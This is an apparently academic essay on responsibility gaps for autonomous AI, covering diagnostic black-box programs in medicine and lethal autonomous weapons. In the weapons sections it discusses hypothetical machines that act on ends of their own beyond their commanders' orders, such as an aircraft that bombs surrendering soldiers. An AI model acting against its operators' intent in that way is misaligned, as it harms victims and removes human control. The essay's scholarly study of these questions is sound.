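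People disagree about whether anyone must also be blamed. Parker and Davies report that giving a patient a single dose of a drug takes between 80 and 200 steps, so an overdose may result from small slips by several people on a badly organized ward. Britain's National Health Service has encouraged a "No Blame Culture" in response. Its defenders argue that it is unfair to blame individuals for failures that the system made likely, and that frightened staff conceal their errors. *Moving Away from the Blame Culture*, a 2024 review, reports that many health professionals do keep quiet for fear of blame and legal trouble.

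Parker and Davies accept that blame is often excessive, but they think the No Blame Culture wrongly removes responsibility as well. On their account, blaming someone means seeing the error as a sign of a serious flaw in the person's character or motives. Holding someone responsible requires only that the person meets the knowledge and control conditions, and it may lead to an apology or more training rather than a punishment. Responsibility also comes in degrees. A senior doctor is more responsible than a junior one for the same bad decision because she knows more and has more control. A nurse who misreads a label at the end of a double shift can therefore be held responsible for her part in the error without being judged a bad nurse.

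Sparrow expected armies to fight worse wars if nobody could be prosecuted for war crimes. In a hospital, the threat of blame can also do harm, because investigators learn about most errors from the people who made them, and those people may stay silent if they fear blame. The likely consequences are therefore a good reason to require named people to explain their medical decisions, but a much weaker reason to blame them.

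### Should regulators ban what leaves a gap?

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, turns the responsibility condition into a rule for regulators, under which they should permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings, including medicine, only if the system itself or its legal representatives are fit to be held responsible for what it does. Otherwise, he fears, people will delegate risky decisions to a machine and then avoid responsibility by citing its unpredictability. He proposes a similar rule for corporations, which can also do more harm than their individual members' faults account for. List doesn't think existing machines qualify as moral agents, so for now people and companies would have to bear the responsibility. As a fallback, he suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for any harm the system does, even if they were not at fault.

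Like List, Lang and colleagues treat whether responsibility gaps can be filled as a key consideration in whether a new technology is permissible. They conclude that doctors may use black-box diagnosis if hospitals and developers volunteer to take on the missing responsibility. They leave open whether the same applies to machines outside medicine.

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that his rule could keep out systems that make fewer mistakes than doctors. Regulators can test such a system, monitor it and take it off the market without anyone being responsible for every error it makes. The objection has force. If doctors miss 80 of every 1,000 cancers and a program misses 50, banning the program would leave 30 more people with an undiagnosed cancer, and many of the doctors' 80 misses would be nobody's fault either.

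List can say that strict liability lets regulators allow the program. According to the reply, this is unfair because it makes someone bear the full cost of harms for which they are, by assumption, not fully responsible. Strict liability also fails to close the moral gap that worried List, because a company that pays without having done anything wrong is no more to blame than it was before. The patient does get compensation, which matters, but patients can be compensated without making anyone liable.

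List's fear that people will use machines to avoid blame is more reasonable, but regulators can deal with it by holding buyers responsible when they are careless, for example when a hospital chooses an untested program because it is cheap.

### Harms that medicine already accepts

Medicine could not function if someone had to be blamed for every injury. Lang and colleagues mention a friend who had a brain tumor removed and then had a severe allergic reaction to the dye used in a follow-up scan. The patient needed a breathing tube. One study they cite found extreme reactions to this kind of dye in 1 to 3 percent of patients. If nothing in a patient's history points to an allergy, nobody could have predicted the reaction. The doctor can explain why the scan was worth the risk, and most people would accept that explanation as sufficient.

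A defender of medical AI can say the same about a program's errors, as long as the program meets the accepted standard of care. Lang and colleagues answer that this begs the question by assuming that whatever meets the standard is morally permissible. They are right that accepted practice can be wrong. But we can also ask whether using the dye is permissible, and we answer by comparing the risks of the scan with the risks of going without it. We don't think we must also find someone to blame for the rare reactions.

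Medicine also relies on treatments that nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder. The ethicist Alex London, whose argument Lang and colleagues discuss, adds that a doctor's overall impression of a patient is often just as opaque and poorly documented. An explanation can even mislead doctors. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscles beneath it, because a theory of how the disease spread implied that they should take out as much tissue as possible. Trials later showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

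A doctor can be answerable for a prescription without knowing how the drug works. If a patient asks why she is getting lithium, her psychiatrist can tell her what her symptoms suggest, how patients like her did in trials and what the side effects are. That gives her a reason for the prescription without explaining the chemistry. A doctor relying on a black-box diagnosis can tell the patient less. The doctor can report how often the program is right, but may be unable to say what in the scan points to cancer, so neither of them can check whether the program picked up on something irrelevant. Some writers call it a "lethal prejudice" to prefer less accurate systems because people can understand them. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends the value of understandable systems against that charge. The disagreement is about how much of a reason patients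 should get, and London's examples show only that the reason need not include a mechanism.

### Compensation without fault in New Zealand

A patient who has a rare reaction may still need money for care and lost wages, and New Zealand pays it without looking for someone at fault. Since 1974 a public scheme has covered accidental injuries of all kinds, and in exchange people cannot sue for compensation for them. A patient injured by medical treatment files a claim with the Accident Compensation Corporation, which runs the scheme. The corporation considers whether the treatment caused the injury and whether the injury was an ordinary consequence of it. An ordinary surgical scar would not qualify, but a nerve that the surgeon cut by accident might. Until Parliament dropped these tests in 2005, patients generally had to show either that a professional had made an error or that the injury was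 both rare and severe. If the corporation accepts the claim, it pays for treatment and rehabilitation and replaces up to 80 percent of lost earnings.

Doctors can still be disciplined. A patient can complain to the Health and Disability Commissioner, who investigates whether a doctor or hospital breached the patient's rights. Serious cases can go to a tribunal with the power to censure, fine or suspend practitioners, or cancel their registration. Compensation doesn't depend on the outcome of the complaint, so a patient who reacts badly to a dye can receive it even if an investigation correctly finds that nobody did anything wrong.

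*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* suggests no-fault insurance for medical AI on similar grounds. Compensation is the strongest practical reason for wanting someone to be liable, and this insurance would provide it, but it would not tell patients what had happened to them. Tigard mentions a proposal for "harm mitigation bodies" where patients could seek financial support or learn how they were harmed.

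### Danaher on tragic choices

The replies so far treat gaps as tolerable in medicine. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we should welcome some of them. He focuses on tragic choices, in which two obligations conflict and neither cancels the other. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, doctors had to decide which patients would get ventilators. A doctor who can save either an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old may choose the younger patient because he probably has more healthy years ahead, and still feel that she has wronged the older one.

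Danaher explains why the feeling persists by borrowing a comparison from Bernard Williams, who thought that conflicting obligations are like conflicting desires rather than conflicting beliefs. If you believe you got married on a Friday and then learn it was a Saturday, the old belief disappears. But if you want to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and you choose Aruba, you may still want to be in New York. Williams thought that an obligation we fail to meet similarly stays with us, as regret.

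People cope with a tragic choice by denying that it was tragic, accepting responsibility for it or delegating it to someone else. Delegating to another person only moves the burden. Danaher's example is the content moderators who look at traumatic material so that other users of social media don't have to. A machine feels no distress, so delegating to it could remove the burden, but only if nobody then holds its users responsible. Danaher would therefore leave some responsibility gaps open. He limits the argument to tragic choices and reliable systems, and warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions. If a delegated decision did unexpected harm, a social insurance fund could compensate the victims.

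The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci denies that delegation reduces responsibility. On his view, managers who let a machine divide a hospital's budget are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies with the case of two farmers who ask an arbitrator to settle a dispute over a field. Their decision to ask may be entirely reasonable, whatever the arbitrator decides. This is a good reply about blame, but an arbitrator can tell the farmers why he drew the boundary where he did, and Danaher's machine might not be able to explain its decision.

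The 80-year-old's daughter may agree that no doctor deserves blame and still want to know why her father didn't get the ventilator. The hospital might have counted his disability against him, or used another patient's records by mistake. She can't challenge either if she is told only that a machine made the choice. Danaher wants open discussion before anyone delegates a tragic choice, so he accepts that someone must answer for the decision to delegate. But he also suggests that an opaque system is sometimes better, because people are spared from seeing how it weighed one patient's claim against another's. That opacity would also leave patients unable to contest a decision on which their lives depend.

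Hospitals have other ways to spare the doctor at the bedside from having to make these choices. They can publish a rule for allocating ventilators, or draw lots between patients with equal claims, and explain to the families what they did. Danaher considers lotteries but argues that some decisions, such as how to fund a whole set of hospitals, involve too many considerations to leave to chance. That is a reason to let a machine help weigh the considerations, but it doesn't justify hiding how much weight each one gets.

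### What clinicians already owe

Giubilini thinks we can learn more about doctors than about AI from arguments about responsibility gaps. Suppose a doctor relies on software that is better than she is at spotting skin cancer, and it misses a case. People who deny that there is a gap say she is still responsible. Since she used the best method available, they must mean that she owes the patient an explanation and perhaps an apology, not that she is to blame. It may be enough to explain that she used the more accurate test. People who insist that there is a gap have to say what else she owed the patient, which could be a minimum level of accuracy, or more time and resources for each diagnosis. In that case the duty probably falls on the health system, and it would have existed without the software.

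The argument works well for a doctor who makes the final decision, which is the case Giubilini has in mind. He largely sets aside systems that diagnose and treat patients with no doctor involved. In *When Doctors and AI Interact*, Verdicchio and Perin (2022) oppose full automation in medicine, but patients' reasons for wanting someone to be responsible support restrictions short of a ban. A company could run an automated clinic if it told patients what they were getting and employed someone with enough knowledge and authority to explain the clinic's failures to them and correct the causes. Without such a person, patients would have good reason to object, even if the machine made fewer mistakes than their doctors.

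## How could delegating the decision to kill leave no one responsible?

An army could appoint an officer to answer for its autonomous weapons, just as a clinic could appoint someone to answer for its diagnostic software. Sparrow thinks that with some weapons this would mean blaming the officer for killings she did not control. He argues by elimination, rejecting each candidate who might be tried for a war crime.

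### Whom to put on trial

Sparrow imagines an aircraft that commits a crime by bombing surrendering soldiers. It acts for a reason of its own, not because of a fault or mistake. It might want to try out its weapons, or even to avenge other robots that the enemy has destroyed.

Sparrow thinks the people who built the aircraft are to blame if they were negligent. If they worked carefully and warned the air force that the aircraft might sometimes attack the wrong people, he thinks responsibility passes to whoever uses it despite the warning, much as it does under Matthias's rule about operating manuals. His more important reason for not blaming the programmers is that the aircraft learns. After a year of missions, its behavior may depend as much on its experience as on its original program, so the programmers can neither predict nor control it. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for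 what their children do after leaving home.

The two reasons are hard to use together. A warning transfers responsibility only for dangers that the programmers knew well enough to describe. Programmers who could warn that the aircraft might bomb prisoners foresaw that danger and should have to justify selling the aircraft. If they couldn't give that warning, the air force never agreed to the risk. The comparison with parents is also too generous to the programmers, because parents don't build their children for a purpose, and programmers can decide whether a weapon keeps learning after delivery.

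Armed forces usually prefer to hold the commander responsible. Sparrow accepts this for artillery shells that land off target, and would accept it for autonomous weapons if autonomy only made them unpredictable. He argues that autonomy does more than that, because unpredictability alone would make weapons less likely to hit what the army wanted to hit, yet armies expect "smart" weapons to be more accurate than ordinary ones. In his view, an autonomous weapon is different because it chooses its targets, and its orders influence that choice without determining it. As weapons gain more of this freedom, it eventually becomes unfair to hold the commander responsible.

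This shows that autonomy and unpredictability are different, but it doesn't explain why a choice by the weapon should excuse the officer. For that, Sparrow relies on the general principle that when an agent acts on ends of its own, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. He admits in a footnote that this is an oversimplification, since other people may be responsible for the agent's circumstances or for helping it. That is a large concession. If I hand a loaded gun to a violent friend, I share responsibility for the shooting even though he chose to pull the trigger. The commander likewise gave the aircraft its bombs and sent it to where the soldiers were.

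The aircraft is the last candidate, and Sparrow rules it out because a machine that can't suffer can't be punished.

### Child soldiers

Sparrow uses child soldiers to argue that the aircraft could be something between a tool, whose user is responsible for what it does, and an agent, which is responsible itself. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes his own decisions, but he doesn't fully understand what killing means, so it would be wrong to punish him as we would punish an adult. Yet the adults who sent him into battle do not control what he does there. This problem remains even when the child is reliable, and a child assassin might be a surer way of killing one particular person than a bomb dropped from a great height. Sparrow writes that when armies of children kill civilians, nobody is responsible for the deaths.

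Sparrow describes a range of agents that are too autonomous for others to be responsible for their actions but not autonomous enough to be responsible themselves. The range has blurry borders. Things with little or no autonomy, like rifles, fall below it, and the people who use them are responsible for their effects. Adults fall above it and are responsible for their own actions. Sparrow expects machines to become autonomous enough to enter this range but doubts that they will ever become autonomous enough to be responsible for what they do.

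Armies could ignore the problem by treating the weapon as a tool and blaming the commander, but that would be unfair to her because she might be punished for something she couldn't control. Blaming nobody would be unfair to the people the weapon kills. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons wrongs either the commander or the victims.

Simpson and Müller accept that children can create responsibility gaps. In 1993 two ten-year-old English boys abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger. If their parents could not reasonably have foreseen the killing, nobody was fully responsible for it. But Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight, is responsible for the people those children killed. Because Kony wanted the killings, Simpson and Müller add a case in which the adult wants no one to get hurt. He gives a learner the keys to a car and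 lets him drive off alone, and the learner crashes. The adult was negligent and is responsible for the crash.

The children in these cases may be equally autonomous, but the adults behaved differently, and a commander who arms a machine and sends it into battle has done far more than the parents of the two boys. So Sparrow's intermediate range may well exist without excusing the people who send those within it to fight. The learner driver example also shows the limit of this reply, because nobody blames the instructor for a crash that happens after the learner has passed his test. Similarly, a commander who properly uses a well-tested weapon is not negligent. If it still kills the wrong people, there may be no one to blame, though she can still be asked why she used it.

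### Is the weapon more like a rifle or a soldier?

In *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapons systems), Oimann (2023) sorts writers by whether they think responsibility gaps exist, whether the gaps are a new moral problem, and whether anyone can close them. She places Sparrow and Matthias among those who think the gaps exist and can't be closed, and Simpson and Müller among those who treat the remaining deaths as accidents. Patrick Taylor Smith thinks the gaps are real but old, because human troops also cause deaths that no one answers for. Others, including Sven Nyholm and Johannes Himmelreich, look for the responsible person in the military hierarchy.

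Oimann argues that much of the disagreement about whether responsibility gaps exist arises because authors compare autonomous weapons to different things. Those who compare them to ordinary weapons usually see no gap, because they regard the machine's decisions as human decisions carried out after a delay. Soldiers have discretion, so authors who compare the weapons to soldiers usually do see a gap. Oimann herself thinks the weapons are more than tools but not moral agents.

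In modern air forces, a human pilot may already decide very little about an attack. Oimann describes Merel Ekelhof's research on how an F-16 attacks a military base with GPS-guided bombs. Other staff plan the mission and approve the target before takeoff. The pilot flies to the right area, enters the coordinates and releases the bomb, and a computer calculates the best moment to release it. This creates no responsibility gap, because somebody else chose the base. If an autonomous weapon finds its own targets, nobody on the staff has chosen the particular thing it hits.

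Part of the decision to kill has moved to the developers, who write or train the software that recognizes targets. Oimann is therefore dissatisfied with authors who say only that developers are responsible for a weapon's design. Those authors also need to explain how developers can answer for what the weapon does in use, which was traditionally the commander's responsibility.

### Does the argument need a machine with reasons of its own?

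Matthias's argument requires only that a machine's makers and users can't sufficiently predict or control it. Sparrow concedes that an officer can be held responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, so his argument also requires that the aircraft in his example have reasons of its own, and it depends on what those reasons are.

In another footnote, Sparrow allows that the aircraft might have nothing we would recognize as a motive and might only weigh the battlefield factors its programmers had specified. An observer would describe the result in terms of reasons because that is the easiest way to make sense of it, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. Sparrow thinks such a calculation could easily lead to a massacre. Designers might well program a weapon to protect its own side's forces, damage enemy morale and collect data on new bombs.

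But those reasons can be traced back to people. Suppose the aircraft gives an attack 8 points for frightening other enemy troops and 5 for not having to guard prisoners, and subtracts 10 for killing men who have surrendered. The total is 3, so it drops its bombs. No human chose this column of soldiers as the target, but someone set the penalty at 10 and someone else approved the aircraft for service, and both owe a full explanation. In a weapon that learns, nobody sets the numbers directly, but people still choose what the training rewards and which tests the weapon has to pass.

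On a stronger reading, the aircraft has in some sense chosen its own goals, as Sparrow says a fully autonomous agent does. The commander would then be much less connected to the bombing. But such a machine would be near the top of Sparrow's range of autonomy, and he doubts that machines will get that far.

He could reply that learned goals fall between those a person writes and those a machine chooses for itself. That seems right. But if the programmers and the commander are excused, it is because they couldn't foresee or influence what the machine would learn. Knowledge and control are ordinary conditions of responsibility, so calling the machine an agent adds little to the excuse.

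### Control over a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that the commander has enough control. He grants that responsibility requires control and that a gap would be a moral problem. He also changes the example. A drone has orders to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs surrendering soldiers because it wrongly classifies them as legitimate. On his definition, a commander controls whether something happens if there is an order she can give such that:

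1. if she gave the order, it would happen in all relevantly similar situations;
2. if she did not give the order, it would not happen in any of them.

An officer who sends a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time controls whether the compound gets bombed, though she never touches the bomb. The officer who sends the drone on patrol does not have this control over whether it bombs the surrendering soldiers, because in many similar situations it would have attacked something else, or nothing. Himmelreich says that she does control a broader outcome, that the drone goes out and bombs some targets or none. He calls this a probabilistic outcome, and the bombing of these soldiers a particular outcome.

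To show that control of the broader kind is enough, he imagines a killer with two captives and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer switches it on and the first captive dies. The killer controlled only whether one of them died, but nobody would excuse him because he couldn't choose which.

The two cases are less alike than they look. Switching on the killer's machine guarantees a death, but launching the drone guarantees only "some targets or none", which covers everything that could happen. Controlling that outcome therefore amounts to controlling whether the drone flies, and Sparrow never denied that the commander controls that.

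The argument is better put in terms of risk, as Himmelreich often puts it. Suppose there is a 2 in 1,000 chance that the drone will attack surrendering soldiers on a mission like this one, and no chance if it stays on the ground. The officer can't control whether the attack happens, but she does control whether the chance is 2 in 1,000 or zero, and we can fairly ask her why she accepted the risk.

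Himmelreich argues that a person can be responsible for a death she did not intend. This answers a possible objection that the killer is responsible because he meant to kill, while the officer meant to obey the law. In Himmelreich's example, an injured climber will die without help, and everyone knows that reaching him is dangerous. The head of the rescue service sends her rangers anyway, and the climber and one ranger die. She wanted the opposite and may not deserve any blame, but she has to explain her decision and perhaps apologize.

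Himmelreich also sets out three claims that can't all be true: the commander doesn't control the particular bombing, responsibility requires control, and the commander is responsible for the particular bombing. Some philosophers reject the first by using a weaker notion of control. Others reject the second, for instance by tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice, as with the epileptic driver who knew he might have a seizure. Himmelreich rejects the third because he thinks the commander is responsible for taking a risk, not for the bombing as such.

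Himmelreich and Sparrow therefore agree more than their articles' titles suggest, since neither holds the officer responsible for that particular bombing. They disagree about whether responsibility for the risk is enough, which depends on what the victims' families are owed. If the families are owed someone to blame, Himmelreich hasn't supplied one, and he says that he is discussing answerability and leaves blame for later. If they are owed reasons, the officer can give quite good ones. She can say how often the drone fails to recognize a surrender, what she did to make that less likely, and why the mission was worth the remaining danger. Unlike a general explanation of why she launched a drone, these reasons bear on how these men died.

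*The Start Button Problem*, by Vincenzo Calderonio, also places the commander's control in the decision to activate the weapon. Calderonio imagines a car factory that runs without people, except for someone who presses a button to start each production cycle. One day a part is missing, and the robots improvise a substitute and build a car that nobody designed. He argues that the robots have not acted, because they had no power to refuse the start signal, whereas someone woken by an alarm clock can choose to stay in bed. In his view, the person who presses the button supplies the last human will behind whatever follows, whether the machine builds a car or kills someone.

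This argument is incomplete, because pressing the button makes someone a cause of what follows, and causes are often blameless. A technician may press it because a general told her to, and the general is then the better person to answer for it. Calderonio says that if the improvised car turns out to be dangerous, holding the worker entirely responsible "may be too much", and he claims only to narrow the responsibility gap. To apply the argument to a commander, he has to add that she could foresee that the weapon might make mistakes, and her responsibility then rests mostly on that foresight.

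He is more persuasive against the comparison with parents. Children grow up and stop needing their parents, while a machine always needs someone to switch it on. Still, a drone on a long flight with no radio link takes its information from its own sensors, and its operator can't call it back. It is then independent of its operator, much as a grown child is of its parents, at least until the flight ends.

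### What the commander could foresee

Himmelreich expects his opponents to appeal to the knowledge condition and say that the commander could not have foreseen the bombing. He replies that anyone can foresee mistakes, because neither soldiers nor machines can perfectly tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones. Armies will test the weapons before using them and tell commanders how often they fail. He thinks it makes no difference whether the drone mistakes the surrendered soldiers for active fighters or, like Sparrow's aircraft, detects their surrender and bombs them anyway, because the commander takes both risks when she sends it.

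Whether a drone misidentifies a target or decides to commit a massacre makes more difference to what its commander knows than Himmelreich allows. Engineers can show a drone thousands of vehicles and count how many it misidentifies. Measuring how often an aircraft will decide that a massacre is worthwhile would be much harder, especially if it does so only in a combination of circumstances nobody thought to test. Knowing that something might go wrong is not enough to show that the commander took that risk, because something might go wrong with every order an officer gives. Suppose a sergeant with a spotless record shoots his prisoners. His captain knew that soldiers occasionally do this, but we would not ordinarily say that she took the risk of a massacre by sending him on patrol. Himmelreich leaves open how unlikely an outcome can be and still count as part of the risk that a commander took.

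But the killing of surrendering soldiers is an odd example of unforeseeable harm. Sparrow himself doubts that machines can recognize a surrender, even when the army confines the machines to a small area. He mentions "surrender beacons", which might be more practical for ships and vehicles than for people on foot. An officer who sends a weapon that can't recognize a surrender to fight infantry should expect it to attack soldiers who are surrendering. She doesn't have to know whether the cause will be faulty perception or faulty priorities. If she sends it without taking precautions, it is fair to blame her in the ordinary way.

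The hard case is the narrower one in which a weapon passes demanding tests, including tests of how it treats people who surrender, and then bombs people who are surrendering for a reason no one anticipated. Its commander can explain why she trusted it. I would not call her guilty, any more than I would a captain whose trusted sergeant turned out to be a murderer.

Oimann raises a practical difficulty about this kind of trust. A captain trains her soldiers and gets to know them, but other people have trained her drone, and it is hard to say how much she should understand about its software. We can hardly expect her to inspect the code, but we can expect her to ask for the test results and to refuse a weapon that comes without any. We can also expect the officials who bought the drone to have read its test results.

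### The soldier's share of the blame

A soldier who commits a war crime bears a share of the blame, though his superiors may bear some too. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, asks what happens to the soldier's share when a machine replaces him. He thinks humans bear all the responsibility, because the machine is a sophisticated tool. He also rejects Sparrow's principle that an agent with its own ends shields everyone else from responsibility. Soldiers fight for the ends of a political community, so if autonomy means acting on ends that are strictly one's own, no soldier has ever acted autonomously in war. Yet we hold both soldiers and commanders responsible for what soldiers do.

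Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American private in Iraq. Green and other soldiers from his platoon raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl, and Green killed her parents and her six-year-old sister. The army had waived its usual standards to enlist him despite a criminal record. Before the murders, he had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman argues that Green's superiors were to blame for leaving him armed, and would have been negligent even if he had never killed anyone. A commander is to blame in the same way if she uses a weapon she should know can't distinguish civilians from soldiers.

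The example justifies blaming people who ignore warnings, but not an officer who had none, so Schieman goes too far in blaming her. Sparrow complains that this would be unfair, and Schieman answers "so much the worse for fairness", because command has always been a heavy burden. He also cites the conviction of General Yamashita as a precedent, but that conviction is open to Walzer's objection that a commander's best efforts sometimes fail. The burden of command can reasonably include a great deal of testing, training and caution, but not guilt for something that no caution would have prevented.

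There is a further problem with using Green's case. If his superiors' blame doesn't depend on his, then replacing him with a machine removes his blame and leaves theirs unchanged. This is a gap if a gap means any shortfall between the harm and the responsibility people bear for it. But as Oimann points out in discussing harms with many contributors, responsibility does not come in a fixed amount that has to be divided up. Green was guilty because of what he wanted and did. If no one behind the machine wanted anything of the kind, there is no further guilt to assign, even though the family may wish there were.

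Schieman is more convincing about how commanders should treat machines that are difficult to classify. He compares them to teenagers, whom the law gives adult freedoms in stages, partly to protect other people. Commanders should likewise give a weapon less freedom than it seems able to handle. The US Navy has done this for decades. Its Captor mine, which entered service in the late 1970s, fired a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. Commanders could decide where and when to lay the mine, though they couldn't correct its targeting once it was in the water. The Navy's Aegis system can shoot down missiles on its own, and crews generally reserve that mode for when there is no time for a human decision and an incoming missile is hard to confuse with an airliner.

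*Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers should work with robots, proposes giving up the demand for control. It argues that control conflicts with autonomy even among people, because a good commander leaves decisions to her subordinates. She can indeed be responsible for an operation without controlling every part of it. But she can leave decisions to a lieutenant because he understands what she is trying to achieve and will answer for his own choices. A machine does neither, so she has to make up for that, mainly by limiting where it goes and what it may attack.

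### The weapons that armies have

Oimann's 2022 survey of weapons includes nothing like Sparrow's aircraft. Israel's Iron Dome shoots down rockets and shells. The SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun on the border with the North, can in theory fire without a human decision, though it is unclear whether the army uses it that way. The Israeli Harop flies over an area looking for targets that meet set criteria and destroys those it finds. An officer who launches a Harop knows what kind of target it will attack, much as the Navy did with its mines.

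The Turkish Kargu-2, a small drone that circles before attacking, uses machine learning to classify what its camera records. A United Nations panel reported that it may have hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya with no data link to an operator. If a drone like this hit a farmer's truck, its makers might be unable to say what in the image had caused the error. This is the problem Matthias describes, but not the one Sparrow describes, because the drone would have misclassified an image rather than decided that the farmer ought to die. An officer can know how often such a drone mistakes trucks for military vehicles and keep it away from roads that farmers use. Sparrow's own reasoning about artillery therefore makes her responsible for the decision to launch it.

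Oimann expects later weapons to move beyond simple tasks in simple surroundings. A weapon that could take a general order, such as clearing a valley of enemy troops, and work out how to do it would be closer to Sparrow's aircraft, and its makers would find it harder to list the ways it might go wrong. It would not be harder to find someone to blame, though, because an officer who has no idea what a weapon might do usually knows this, and sending it toward people anyway is reckless. Sparrow's dilemma arises only when everyone had good reason to be confident in the weapon but turned out to be mistaken.

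## How could delegating a medical decision leave no one responsible?

A hospital has good reason to trust a diagnostic program that finds more cancers than its doctors do, even though the program will miss some. Google trained one such program on 91,000 mammograms from Britain and the United States. Lang and colleagues report that it reduced missed cancers by 9.4 percent and false alarms by 5.7 percent compared with American radiologists, but sometimes missed a cancer that all six radiologists in a test had found. They argue that when a doctor makes such an error by relying on a black-box program, some of the responsibility for the harm belongs to nobody.

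### The deferring radiologist

In their main example, which is imaginary, a radiologist suspects from a patient's X-ray that a tumor is malignant. A black-box program that is more accurate and less biased than he is classifies the tumor as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the program several times before and been wrong, so he defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumor is malignant, treatment starts too late, and the patient dies. Without the program, the radiologist would have trusted his own judgment.

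The doctor had more control than an officer who launches a drone without knowing whom it will encounter, because he had the patient's X-ray in front of him and could have recommended the biopsy. Any excuse therefore has to rest on the knowledge condition for responsibility. He knew that the program sometimes missed cancers, but not that it had missed this one, and he couldn't find out why its result differed from his.

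The hospital chose the program and could have made a rule for such conflicts, for example that the patient always gets a biopsy. Its managers knew, or should have known, how often the program was wrong, but they never saw this patient's X-ray. The developer chose the training images and decided how strong the signs of cancer had to be for the program to report it. Its engineers knew roughly how many cancers the program would miss, but not which ones. So the radiologist, the hospital and the developer all knew of the risk that a patient would die this way and had some control over it, but none of them knew that this particular result was wrong.

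Lang and colleagues doubt that this ignorance is wholly innocent, and it would excuse people only if it were. They use the philosopher Holly Smith's term "benighting act" for an act that culpably puts people in a worse position to know. A hospital that adopts a black box gives up some insight into its own diagnoses, but if it refuses, it is left with the errors and biases of its doctors. Lang and colleagues conclude that the hospital will be culpably ignorant of something either way. This seems too harsh. If every option leaves a hospital ignorant of something and it picks the one that saves the most patients, its ignorance is hard to call a fault. Lang and colleagues argue more convincingly that clinicians and hospitals are responsible for choosing to rely on the program, but not for its individual results.

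### Four things a black box makes difficult

Lang and colleagues list four gaps that a case like the radiologist's may contain:

1. **Anticipatory gap:** nobody can foresee when, where or for which patients the program will be wrong, and prevent the harm.
2. **Explanatory gap:** nobody can tell the patient or the family how the program reached its result.
3. **Retrospective accountability gap:** nobody is responsible afterward for the harm, whether that means paying compensation, changing the rules or making amends in person.
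4. **Corrective gap:** nobody can find out what caused the error or instruct the program not to repeat it.

One argument for responsibility gaps starts from the principle that "ought" implies "can", meaning that people have a duty only if they are able to fulfill it. Doctors can normally anticipate mistakes, explain a diagnosis, account for harm and change their practice. When the diagnosis comes from a black box, it is unclear whether anyone can do these things, and therefore whether anyone has a duty to do them.

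The principle that people have a duty to do only what they can do may undermine the argument that delegation leaves a gap in responsibility. If nobody can explain a program's result, then nobody has a duty to explain it, and nobody has failed in a duty. The argument therefore also requires the claim that the patient is still owed an explanation. That claim is plausible when the hospital could have bought a program whose results doctors can explain, and weaker when no such program works as well.

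The gaps are also narrower than they appear in the list. Engineers can measure how often a program fails on small tumors or on images from older machines, and warn hospitals about it. They can retrain it on the cancers it missed without knowing why it missed them, and a hospital can stop using it. A patient's widow can be compensated even if nobody understands the neural network. The explanatory gap, which concerns answerability, is the hardest to narrow. Only the retrospective gap is about who bears responsibility for harm already done, which is what Matthias had in mind.

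### Why a better program makes blame harder

Lang and colleagues think that the more a program outperforms doctors, the stronger their duty to follow it. If the radiologist had a duty to follow the program, we can hardly blame him for doing so. So improving the program makes it harder to blame him for the errors it still makes.

There are no figures for the radiologist, but *Percentages and reasons* (Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler, 2024) describes a hypothetical doctor who is right 85 percent of the time and a program that is right 95 percent of the time. To see how good the program has to be, suppose that such a doctor sees 4,000 tumors, half of them malignant, that doctor and program are each as accurate with malignant tumors as with benign ones, and that their errors are unrelated. The table covers only the tumors that the doctor considers malignant and the program classifies as benign.

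| Program's accuracy | Actually malignant | Actually benign | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 85 | 285 | 23 percent |
| 99 percent | 17 | 297 | 5 percent |
| 99.9 percent | about 2 | about 300 | less than 1 percent |

With the 95 percent program, the radiologist would be careless to skip the biopsy. The program is right in most of these conflicts, but almost one patient in four has cancer, and a biopsy is usually far less dangerous than an untreated malignant tumor. The program's greater accuracy alone doesn't excuse him. With the 99.9 percent program, he would have to send about 300 people for needless biopsies to find two cancers, and few people would blame him for deferring to the program.

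The difficulty is therefore real, but it is greatest where errors are fewest. The doctor would miss 300 of the 2,000 cancers if he worked alone, and two if he always deferred to the best program in the table.

Lang and colleagues consider the objection that the radiologist gave in too quickly. They reply that there was little else to expect of him, since he knew that the program was more accurate and he had no way to find out why he and the program disagreed. They also doubt that calling in a second doctor helps, because that doctor may have the same biases as the first. But a biopsy would test the tumor itself rather than add another opinion about the X-ray, and they don't say whether the chance of cancer in their example was low enough to do without one.

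Fear of blame could distort a doctor's decision about whether to overrule a program. A doctor who wrongly overrules an excellent program will look much worse than one who makes the same error by following it. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, warns that doctors may feel pressure to defer once using AI becomes part of the standard of care. They might then ignore their own doubts even when a further test would be worthwhile.

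Choosing a treatment differs from diagnosing a tumor, which a biopsy can confirm as malignant, because no test shows how much risk a patient ought to accept. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of internal bleeding. An imaginary program recommends a full dose of blood thinners, which raise the risk of bleeding, while the doctor would rather give no drugs and watch the patient closely. The medical guidelines don't settle the question, and the patient is worried about blood thinners after bad experiences with them. Pozzi and colleagues point out that it makes less sense to speak of accuracy in this case.

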